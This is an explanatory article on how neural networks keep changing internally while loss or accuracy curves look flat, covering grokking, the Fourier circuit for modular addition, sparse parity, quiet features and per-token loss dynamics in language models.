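# Changes inside a neural network while its loss or accuracy stays flat

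## What do loss and accuracy leave out?

Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion weights, learned to match English verbs to their subjects ("the key to the cabinet is", "the keys to the cabinet are") in the first 2% of its training and kept the skill to the end. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, examined saved copies of the model and found that two of its attention heads carried the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb early on, but a different head had become the most important by step 18,000 of 143,000. Accuracy on the test sentences fell modestly, from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end, which doesn't show that the heads' roles had changed.

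People who train neural networks mostly follow two numbers. Loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure answers, which training reduces. Accuracy is the share of questions the network gets right. A network can keep learning while both curves are flat, although people usually take flat curves to mean that learning has stalled or finished. Researchers who look inside networks have found many such cases, from small networks that do arithmetic to language models the size of pythia-1b. Few of these curves are perfectly flat (pythia-1b's accuracy moved by four points), so it matters how much each one moved.

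### The basic terms

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear functions in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*. Training changes the weights in many small steps, using examples called the *training data*. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of all the weights at one step. Researchers set aside other examples, the *held-out* or test data, to check whether what the network has learned carries over to examples it wasn't trained on.

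A network that picks among several answers gives each one a score and predicts the one with the highest score. *Test accuracy* is the share of held-out examples it predicts correctly. The scores can be turned into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. The *cross-entropy loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the examples. It is 0 if the correct answer always has probability 1, and log *p* if the probability is always spread evenly over *p* answers. The *margin* is the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, so the prediction is correct exactly when the margin is positive.

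Many training recipes also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of the loss.

Language models such as pythia-1b are transformers, a type of network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that moves information from some positions in the text to others; pythia-1b has 16 layers with 8 heads in each. A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example pairs an *induction head* with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" later appears again. The earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so the position of "Lovelace" carries the mark "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head matches that mark and raises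 the score of "Lovelace" as the next word.

Researchers use *ablation* to find out which components a behaviour depends on. They remove a component, or replace its output with an average, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. The result holds for the inputs tested. On other inputs, a different component might compensate, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

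### Three ways for a change to escape the metric

Accuracy does not depend on confidence. Suppose a network scores three possible answers, and the first is correct. Scores of (2, 1, 0) give the correct answer a probability of about 0.67, for a loss of about 0.41. Scores of (10, 5, 0) give it a probability above 0.99, for a loss of about 0.007. The loss is about sixty times lower and the margin between the top two scores has grown from 1 to 5, but accuracy is the same because the correct answer has the highest score in both cases.

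Conversely, we can infer very little about the loss from perfect accuracy. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, call a network *fitted* when every training example has a positive margin. They note that a fitted network can have any training loss between 0 and log *p*, where *p* is the number of possible answers. In one of their tasks, which has 31 possible answers, a network can get every training example right with a loss close to zero or just under 3.43, the loss from giving every answer equal probability.

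Switching from accuracy to loss removes that problem, but loss is still an average, so opposite changes on different examples can cancel out. If the loss on half of the examples rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the loss on the other half falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the average stays at 0.5. The same can happen with average accuracy. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) found that early in the training of small Pythia models, accuracy rose sharply on some sentence types while it fell sharply on others.

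A flat training loss means only that the mean log-probability of the correct answers on the training data isn't changing. It doesn't directly constrain the network's answers on other data, so held-out accuracy can rise while the training loss stays flat.

The remaining way is stranger, because here the network's behaviour does not change at all. Different weights can compute exactly the same function. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose such a unit multiplies its input by 3, subtracts 1, applies the ReLU and sends the result onward through an outgoing weight of 4. For an input of 2 the unit computes 5 and passes on 20. Now double the incoming weight and the constant, to 6 and −2, and halve the outgoing weight to 2. The unit computes 10 and still passes on 20. The same holds for every input, since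 for any positive α

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the rescaling rule for any unit in any hidden layer. It also notes that reordering the units of a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that reordering works with any type of unit, while rescaling depends on a property of ReLU that the smooth S-shaped functions used in some networks (sigmoid and tanh) lack.

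Weight changes that leave a network's function intact can still alter measurements of its interior. A common method is to record the activity of the hidden units for many inputs and compare which inputs produce similar activity. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, built small ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. They proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, the function-preserving weight changes they considered affect hidden activity through only three operations: scaling a unit's activity, duplicating it, and adding new units. For example, an added unit with an outgoing weight of zero can respond strongly to the input without affecting the network's output.

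A flat curve can hide two kinds of change. In the first, the network's outputs change, but only in their confidence or in ways that cancel out in the average, and a finer measurement of the outputs would reveal it. The second comes from exact symmetries, where the weights change but the outputs stay the same on every input, so the change can be detected only by inspecting the weights or the hidden activity. A change in an internal measurement therefore does not by itself show that the network now computes something different.

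Pythia-1b falls somewhere in between. Its accuracy changed slightly, so the early and late checkpoints do not compute the same function, but they use different heads to give mostly the same answers to the test sentences. Accuracy on this one test cannot show whether they would also agree on quite different sentences.

### Smooth progress and sudden scores

A metric with a threshold can turn steady internal progress into a flat line followed by a jump. Suppose an internal score *s* rises smoothly over training, and the reported metric is 0 while *s* is below a threshold τ and 1 once *s* reaches it. The metric then jumps from 0 to 1 even though *s* rises smoothly through τ. Accuracy is a metric of this type, with the margin as the score and zero as the threshold.

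Zhao gives an example in which the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question, but some wrong answer always remains slightly more probable. Accuracy therefore stays at zero, while the cross-entropy loss falls from about 4.6 to 0.8.

When a test has many questions, the shape of the accuracy curve depends on when each question's margin crosses zero. Accuracy rises gradually if the margins cross at widely different times and sharply if they cross together. Strict scoring rules make the flat part longer. In the test that Yao and colleagues used, a model gets credit only if it chooses the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of a sentence. At steps 256 and 512, the models tended to choose the singular verb whatever the subject was, and they scored below 2%. The same models would have scored about 50% if each sentence had earned credit separately.

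This argument became prominent through a dispute about *emergent abilities*, skills that seem to be absent in smaller language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. These abilities are plotted against model size rather than training time, but the same logic applies. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they re-plotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, but allowed that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

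The choice of metric does not explain every jump in accuracy. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), researchers replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (a squared error of the predicted probabilities). Performance still began to improve only once the model's general training loss had dropped below a certain value.

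The upshot for flat curves seems to me to be fairly modest.

Accuracy changes only when the network's scores cross a threshold, so it can stay flat or jump suddenly while the network improves steadily. Cross-entropy loss has no such threshold, so a sudden fall in it means the scores changed quickly.

### Three kinds of flat stretch

A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which a stated metric changes by less than a stated amount. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan call a window of training steps a 10% plateau if the highest loss in the window is at most 10% above the lowest. This standard is strict when the loss is low. If the loss falls from 0.010 to 0.005, the highest loss is 100% above the lowest, although the curve would look flat on an ordinary plot.

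Plateaus occur at different points in training, and they hide different things.

Some plateaus come *before the network has learned the task*. The loss stays high, then drops steeply. Chen, Lau and colleagues (*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, 2023) observed several such plateaus in a row in a very small network that has to represent many features in two dimensions. Each drop came with a rearrangement of the weights. The puzzle here is what the network is doing before the drop.

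Other plateaus come after a network has fitted its training data but before it generalises. The network answers every training example correctly but fails on held-out ones until much later. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, in all 20 runs, training accuracy stayed at 100% and training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. Here the progress showed in held-out accuracy but not in the training curves. In other cases of grokking, held-out accuracy also stays flat for a long time before it rises.

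Finally, a network can keep changing after its held-out performance has levelled off. Pythia-1b's change of heads is one example. Another is a network that becomes simpler at a nearly constant loss, which researchers track with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how freely the weights can vary without affecting the loss. With the earlier plateaus, people can tell from a later improvement that something had been changing. After performance has levelled off, there may never be such a signal, and people can discover the change only by looking inside the network or testing it on new kinds of input.

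### What "phase transition" means here

Papers on training often describe a fast internal change as a *phase transition*, a term from physics. When water boils, for example, its density changes abruptly at a certain temperature. Strictly defined, a phase transition is a point where the free energy, a quantity that determines which state of a system is stable, stops being a mathematically smooth function of temperature or some other control. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that this can happen only in the limit of infinitely many components, so no finite system has a phase transition in the strict sense. This makes no practical difference for a glass of water, which has an enormous number of molecules, but it may for a network with a few hundred units.

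In the literature on training, the term usually means only that the internal structure changes fast relative to the length of the training run. Zhao accepts this looser use if researchers name an *order parameter*, a number that is small in one regime and large in the other, and preferably not the metric whose jump they want to explain. If only test accuracy jumps, the threshold argument may fully explain the jump.

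Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transition. *Dynamical* transitions are the drops visible on a training curve, and their formal status is unclear. *Bayesian* transitions are precisely defined changes in the posterior, the probability distribution over possible weights given the data. As the number of training examples grows, most of the probability can shift from one region of weights to another, typically from a simple solution with a higher loss to a more complex one with a lower loss. Chen and colleagues propose that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one. Their evidence comes from the very small network described above, and the proposal remains a conjecture for language models.

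## What is a network learning on a plateau that ends in a sudden improvement?

The idea that a network can keep learning while its curve stays flat owes much to an experiment on arithmetic tables. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer with about 400,000 weights on operations such as division modulo 97. Numbers in this arithmetic wrap round to 0 after 96, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so every answer is one of 97 numbers. The network saw half of the division table and had to fill in the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols were numbers.

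Training accuracy was close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised its half of the table and would never generalise.

Only the accuracy was flat, though. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so by that measure the network was getting worse on the held-out problems for most of the plateau.

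The delay between fitting the training data and generalising isn't always long. Power and colleagues found long delays when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. When a network learning to compose permutations of five objects trained on 25–30% of the operation table, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the training and held-out curves stayed closer together. A flat held-out curve may also never jump. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network didn't generalise within the steps allowed, even with 95% of the table.

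Grokking is weaker outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on images of handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only with a slightly unusual training set-up.

### A circuit that adds by turning

Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found that the numbers lay in a ring. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out why in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using all of those training pairs at every step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 steps.

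The network adds numbers modulo 113 by rotating around a circle. The numbers 0 to 112 are equally spaced around the circle, so the number *a* sits at *a*/113 of a full turn. Adding *b* means rotating by a further *b*/113 of a turn. For 50 + 80, the total is 130/113 of a turn. The full turn returns to the start, leaving 17/113, which is the position of 17, or 130 modulo 113.

A network has no circle to turn, but it can store coordinates and multiply them. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113; *k* sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle, and the literature calls it a frequency. The network's first layer converts *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. The attention heads and the layer after them then combine these values according to two school identities:

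$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output layer gives every possible answer *c* a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This is largest, at 1, when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113.

One frequency would be enough to pick the correct answer, but only by a narrow margin, since the correct answer would score 1 and the nearest wrong answer cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. This widens the margin because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at the others. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

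Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. When they deleted everything except the five frequencies from the network's scores, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the rest of the scores had made the predictions slightly worse. When they deleted the ten directions inside the network that carry those frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each), the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

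### Two losses that follow the circuit

Once the researchers knew which algorithm the trained network used, they could look for it earlier in training. They rewrote the network's scores as a sum of waves over the grid of *a* and *b* and computed two new losses.

The *restricted loss* is the loss computed from only a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies. It falls when the circuit can do the task by itself.

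The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after removing only the key waves. A memorised answer uses a little of every frequency, so removing five of them should hardly affect it. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network begins to depend on the circuit for its training answers.

| Phase | Steps | Held-out loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
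| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

Nanda and colleagues describe the training loss and the held-out loss as flat during the 8,000 steps of circuit formation. The network kept giving the same correct answers to the training problems, but it was replacing the method it used to compute them. The sum of the squared weights, a cruder measure, fell smoothly during this phase and then sharply during cleanup, which is a hint that weight decay drives the process.

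Held-out accuracy did not improve until the circuit was already there. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from leftover memorisation, which adds noise to the scores on unseen problems. Until cleanup, that noise is large enough to spoil the circuit's answer. For example, if the circuit raises the right answer's score by 2 but the noise raises a wrong answer's score by 3, accuracy does not improve. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar three-stage account for two-layer networks, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies the final solution does not need.

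These measures have an obvious weakness as monitoring tools. The key frequencies come from the finished network, so nobody could have computed either loss while that network was still training. They are also specific to addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two substitutes for other modular operations, one for how few frequencies dominate a layer and one for how strongly its weights lean towards pure sines or cosines. The first works well for addition and the second for multiplication, so even within modular arithmetic the right measure depends on the task. (The local learning coefficient, which researchers have also applied to grokking, needs no knowledge of the circuit.)

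### Generalising while the training loss stays at 1.5

In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's runs with addition modulo 31, held-out accuracy climbed while the training loss was flat but still far above zero. The loss therefore had room to fall, unlike in grokking as people usually study it, where the training loss is close to zero during the plateau and could be flat for that reason alone.

The network has a single hidden layer of 512 ReLU units. It trained on 768 of the 961 possible pairs, with the other 193 held out. The loss fell to about 0.8 around step 1,900, then rose to about 1.5 by step 4,500, the start of the window. Within the window, the loss varied by 6–8%.

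To guard against picking a convenient stretch, the researchers fixed the settings and the window before drawing the 20 starting points and data splits they report. Finding the settings took two searches. The first, of 96 runs modulo 17, found nothing suitable. The second, of 48 runs, used held-out accuracy in its selection rule and produced the final settings. The 20 fresh runs show that the result is reliable under these settings, but they are little evidence of how often it would occur under others.

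#### What changed in the hidden layer

The task depends only on the sum *a* + *b*, so a useful hidden unit should respond similarly to all pairs with the same sum. The *Fourier fraction* measures how far this is true. Average each unit's response over all the pairs that share a sum, and compare the variance of those averages with the variance of the raw responses:

$$A_H = \frac{\sum_m \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_m \mid a+b]\big)}{\sum_m \operatorname{Var}(h_m)}$$

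Here *h*ₘ is the response of unit *m*, and the averages run over the whole table. The fraction is 1 if every unit responds only to the sum and 0 if no unit's average response depends on the sum. In the 20 runs, the fraction rose from about 0.02 to about 0.12.

A fraction of 1 is not a realistic target. In a related network that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, even the solution with the largest possible margin has a fraction of only 0.4, because squaring also produces terms unrelated to the sum. Over the window, the part of the activity that depends on the sum grew by only 22–31%, while the total variance shrank to about a fifth of its starting value. Most of the increase in the fraction therefore came from the network losing irrelevant activity, which resembles the cleanup phase above.

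#### A better output layer was available early

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan took a snapshot of the hidden layer at regular intervals and fitted a new output layer to it by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), using only the training pairs. They used this new layer only to test whether the hidden features already contained enough information to answer the held-out problems, and never put it into the network.

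The refitted layer reached 90% held-out accuracy at step 6,500 in every run. The network itself first reached 90% more than 3,000 steps later, between steps 9,631 and 11,665. At step 6,000, the refitted layer was already above 70%, while the network was still at 5.7% or less.

So the hidden layer was useful well before the network's own output layer made good use of it. But the ridge penalty has a fixed size and the features shrink a good deal during the window, so the comparison cannot separate a change in what the features encode from a change in their scale.

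#### How flat was it, and how special?

The training loss did fall slightly, by 1.5–3.4%, between the points where held-out accuracy crossed 10% and 90%. To test whether the network could recover without any such fall, the researchers preregistered an experiment on addition modulo 23. It required 18 of 20 runs to succeed, but only 10 did. A second preregistered test required recovery only to 50% accuracy, and all 20 new runs passed. The results support only the narrower claim that held-out accuracy can rise from almost nothing to 50% with no meaningful fall in the training loss.

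The training method is also unusual. Every update has a fixed length, whereas in ordinary gradient descent a small gradient produces a small step. The hidden weights also move equally far along each of the gradient's independent directions. This makes it less surprising that the weights keep changing while the loss is flat, though a fixed step length doesn't by itself make those changes useful.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove two theorems about networks of this kind. In one, held-out accuracy goes from 0 to 100% while the training loss doesn't change. Some hidden units in the constructed network respond only to held-out inputs and push their answers the wrong way. Weight decay gradually shrinks these units, which doesn't affect the training loss because they don't contribute to the training scores. The theorem requires a hand-built starting point and a very large hidden layer, with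 at least 515,302 units at modulus 101. The other theorem allows a random split of the data and an arbitrarily low training loss, but it also starts from a constructed network. Neither shows that training from ordinary random weights would reach such a point.

In deeper networks, the result holds in some settings but is sensitive to the training setup. The researchers selected a band around the peak of the training loss without looking at held-out accuracy. To pass, a run needed most of its rise in held-out accuracy to fall inside that band, along with perfect training accuracy, a gain in the Fourier fraction and a final accuracy of at least 99%. At modulus 31, networks with three, four and five hidden layers passed in 40, 39 and 38 of 40 runs. Networks with two hidden layers passed in 34, which missed the success threshold set beforehand. When the researchers changed the modulus to 23, doubled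 the width, or replaced the special hidden-layer update with a plain normalised gradient, no run passed. With retuned settings at moduli 47 and 61, only 9 of 160 runs passed, although 155 met a looser criterion that lets the loss rise.

Transformers needed a further adjustment. In a one-block transformer working modulo 113, the training loss fell by 7–10% while held-out accuracy rose, so the loss did change. The researchers then multiplied all the scores by a factor that shrinks slowly during training, which lowers the network's confidence. With this adjustment, the loss rose by a median of 33% while held-out accuracy climbed, and every training pair was still correct at every check. With two blocks, no run passed, because the network later got some training pairs wrong again and held-out accuracy slipped back too.

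I read these results as showing only that a network can learn to generalise while its training loss stays flat or even rises. Keeping the loss flat took deliberate tuning to balance improving answers against falling confidence.

### Learning with no visible success at all

In grokking, the network has already fitted its training data when the plateau begins. On other plateaus, it performs at chance even on its training data. These are harder to explain because it is not clear what could move the weights toward a solution.

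The clearest example is *sparse parity*. The input is a random string of *n* bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of *k* particular bits. The network must learn which bits those are. If 3 of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible triples.

This is hard because a nearly correct guess does no better than chance. Suppose the label is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and a learner guesses *x*₁*x*₂*x*₄. The guess matches the label when their product is +1. Since *x*₁² = *x*₂² = 1, that product is *x*₃*x*₄, which is +1 exactly half of the time. Every other wrong triple also matches the label half of the time, however many correct bits it contains.

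Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this problem, with fresh random strings at every step so that there was nothing to memorise. Nearly all of them showed a long stretch with no apparent progress and then a rapid fall in error. (Two networks with a polynomial activation were exceptions, and their error fell steadily from the start.)

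The evidence suggests that the weights do not wander at random during a plateau until they happen upon the answer. If training were a random search, the first try would be the most likely to succeed, and some runs would finish very early. In a million runs on small problems, none did. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different random data also finished at similar times, so the starting weights largely determined how long each run took.

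#### Why the gradient still contains a signal

The explanation lies in a difference between the pushes on individual weights, which can be worked out for a single ReLU unit. Early in training, when the network's output is near zero, the average push on the weight of bit *i* is proportional to the average of

$$[\text{unit on}] \times \text{label} \times x_i,$$

where the first factor is 1 if the unit's weighted input is positive and 0 if not. If bit *i* is one of the *k* bits that matter, *x*ᵢ cancels its own copy inside the label and leaves a product of *k* − 1 bits. If it isn't, *x*ᵢ joins the others and makes a product of *k* + 1 bits. A unit that roughly adds up its inputs tends to be more strongly correlated with products of fewer bits, so the relevant weights get the larger push.

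If two of five input bits determine the label and a unit gives all five the same weight, the gradient averaged over the 32 possible strings has size 3/16 for the weight on a relevant bit and 1/16 for the weight on an irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*.

So every step favours the right weights a little, even while the network's accuracy is no better than chance. As the number of bits grows, both averages shrink and the plateau gets longer. A proof for an idealised network shows that, when it is trained in very small steps, its error is at least 49% for almost all of the time before it converges. During that time, its accuracy stays within a percentage point of chance while its weights move steadily towards the answer.

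### Intermediate results and half-solutions

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a more recognisable kind of progress than growing weights, namely the intermediate results that a person would write down. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication, searching a graph, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. No network saw the same example twice. They did 18,544 training runs in total, with widely varying amounts of computation.

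For six of the tasks, the best loss achievable with a given amount of computation changed little at first and then fell steeply. Before the steep fall, the loss was roughly constant for addition but declined gradually for multiplication and one of the graph tasks.

To find out what the networks had learned during the slow part, the researchers used *probes*, simple linear models that predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. If a probe does better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network, training has made information about that quantity easier to extract with a linear model. In binary addition, for instance, probes could predict the carry at early positions of the sum before the loss had begun to fall. The researchers call such features *quiet*. They found them both when they compared networks trained with different amounts of computation and within single training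 runs.

The network computes carries without getting better at predicting the output, and Naidu and colleagues suggest this is because these tasks are all or nothing. A correct carry improves the next output digit only if the network also has the right input bits in place and can combine them. This explanation is plausible, and it resembles the parity problem, where knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer.

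Other networks get part of the task right during the plateau. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) gave a one-layer transformer a list of 16 numbers. The network had to copy the first number and then, at each later position, output the sum of that position's number and the previous number in the list, modulo 17. It quickly learned to copy the first number. At the remaining positions it tended to repeat itself, and within about 50 training steps, about 80% of its outputs were the same as the next output.

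The network's internal activity had a matching defect, in that it hardly differed from one output position to another. At each position the network holds a long list of numbers, which one can think of as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Gopalani and Hu measured the cosine of the angle between the arrows at different positions, which is 1 when they point the same way. The average, excluding the first position, rose to about 0.95. This similarity was absent before training, appeared in the first few steps, and faded as the network improved.

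To solve the task, the attention head must attend to the right two numbers for each output. The share of its total attention on those numbers rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, this share was clearly growing while the loss barely fell.

The two symptoms also appeared in real language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the cosine rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within the first few training steps, and many outputs consisted of a single repeated token. In OLMo-2, another open model, with 7 billion weights, the cosine was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. This supports the idea that the repetition isn't limited to toy tasks. It doesn't show that language models gradually learn correct attention while their loss stays flat, which would be more interesting.

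### Does the hidden progress cause the jump?

A feature that appears before a jump may be a step toward it or may just happen to come first, and we can't tell which from timing alone.

Naidu and colleagues tested their quiet features by ablation. For a probe with weights *w* and constant *b*, they replaced the internal activity *x* with the nearest point at which the probe is completely undecided:

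$$x^* = x - \frac{w^\top x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For addition with 16-bit numbers, removing the carry lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points more than removing a random direction did. The difference was 50 points for 32-bit numbers and 75 for 64-bit numbers. In the graph search, removing the list of places still to visit lowered accuracy by 44 points.

Some features mattered less. In the addition task, one quiet feature is the next bit of the first number. Removing it made no difference with 16-bit numbers, but caused a 93-point drop with 32-bit numbers and a drop of only 6 points with 64-bit numbers. In multiplication, removing it made no significant difference. A probe can evidently find information that the network doesn't use, or that it also has elsewhere.

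The large effects show that a network which can do the task relies on these features. They don't show whether the features ended the plateau, because accuracy can fall by 75 points only in a network that has already left it. For many quiet features, the probes also did worse again after the drop in loss, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations.

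Finding out what ends a plateau requires intervening during training, as Gopalani and Hu did. They multiplied the attention paid to the correct positions by a constant. When they used a factor of 10 from the first step, the network learned the task sooner, with less repetition and a peak cosine similarity of about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged the plateau. In another experiment, they copied the attention weights and input embeddings from a finished network, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch, which eliminated the plateau. The plateau remained when they did the same with the embeddings alone or with the layers after attention.

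This is the best causal evidence discussed here, because changing the suspected cause, attention, also changed the plateau. It identifies attention as the bottleneck in that task, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't explained why correct attention takes so long to learn.

Grokking seems to work differently. If the interference account is right, the new circuit is good enough before the jump, but the network must still get rid of what it memorised. Deleting the memorised part of the scores by hand should then reveal the solution early. The falling restricted loss supports this, but it relies on frequencies chosen with hindsight. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoided hindsight by keeping only the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training data and dropping the rest of the scores in their one-block transformer. What remained reached 50% held-out accuracy about 700 steps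 before the full network did. They had only removed scores, so the discarded ones must have been lowering the accuracy.

This makes it hard to tell from a circuit's growth when a jump will come. Nanda and colleagues could watch their circuit form over thousands of steps, but they say they had no way to predict when the held-out loss would drop.

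## What does averaging the loss over many examples hide?

Take a test with two questions, each with two possible answers. One network gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.6. The first network gets one question right, because 0.4 is less than a half. The second gets both right. Yet their mean losses are the same:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.4) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.6 + \ln 0.6) \approx 0.51$$

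The mean loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the product of the probabilities, which is 0.36 in each. A network could move gradually from the first state to the second while the product stayed at 0.36. Its loss curve would be flat while its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%.

### Sudden steps that add up to a smooth curve

One remedy is to plot a separate loss curve for each example, which for a language model is one token in its context. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen did this for a million unseen tokens in five training runs. The losses of individual tokens sometimes jumped or dropped suddenly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, these changes happened at consistent points across runs.

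On a larger scale, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, did over 110 training runs with models of 290 million to 6 billion weights. They found that a token's loss typically stays high for a while, drops over a short stretch of training and then stays low. They described the loss of token *i* at step *a* with an S-shaped curve:

$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(a - \tau_i))\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

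Here τ is the step at the middle of the drop, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness and ℓ^post is the loss after it. The loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so the timing seems to depend mostly on the token.

The overall loss curve is smooth because the loss on individual tokens drops at different times, with many drops early in training and fewer and fewer later. If the loss on one token in 10,000 drops by 3, the mean falls by only 0.0003. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, Wang and colleagues reconstructed the slope of the overall loss curve from the average shape of a drop and the distribution of drop times. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) derived a similar result mathematically in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, for a two-layer network that learns to imitate another network. It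 learns each of the other network's neurons abruptly, but the total loss falls smoothly.

The S-shaped fit gives each token one main change. Real token losses are noisier than that, and some of them rise.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Rising losses on individual tokens matter a good deal after the first few thousand steps of training, according to Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They trained language models with 14 to 472 million weights for about 262,000 steps. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve looks like two straight lines that meet around step 5,000 or 6,000, at a bend the researchers call *loss deceleration*. In the model with 144 million weights, doubling the length of training lowers the loss by about 14% before the bend and by about 1.6% after it. After the bend, the fitted line still falls, but only from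 3.25 to 2.98 over the remaining 98% of training.

The mean could slow down like this because the token losses are changing less, or because their changes increasingly cancel out. To separate the two explanations, Mircea and colleagues measured the average size of the changes, *M*, and the share that cancels, *D*:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta \ell_i|, \qquad D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta \ell_i|}, \qquad |\Delta L| = M(1-D)$$

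Suppose one token's loss falls by 0.6 and another's rises by 0.4. The average size of the changes is 0.5 and the mean loss falls by 0.1, so *D* is 0.8. *D* is 0 if every token improves and 1 if the increases and decreases in loss cancel completely.

Mircea and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the one at twice as many steps. Around the bend in the loss curve, the average size of the change in a token's loss (*M*) fell from 0.75 to 0.5, while the fraction of that change canceled out in the mean (*D*) rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The change in the mean loss therefore shrank from 0.375 to 0.025, a factor of 15. Smaller token changes account for a factor of 1.5, and cancellation for a factor of 10. The average token's loss was still changing by 0.5 with each doubling of training, 20 times the change in the mean. The paper calls this cancellation *zero-sum learning*.

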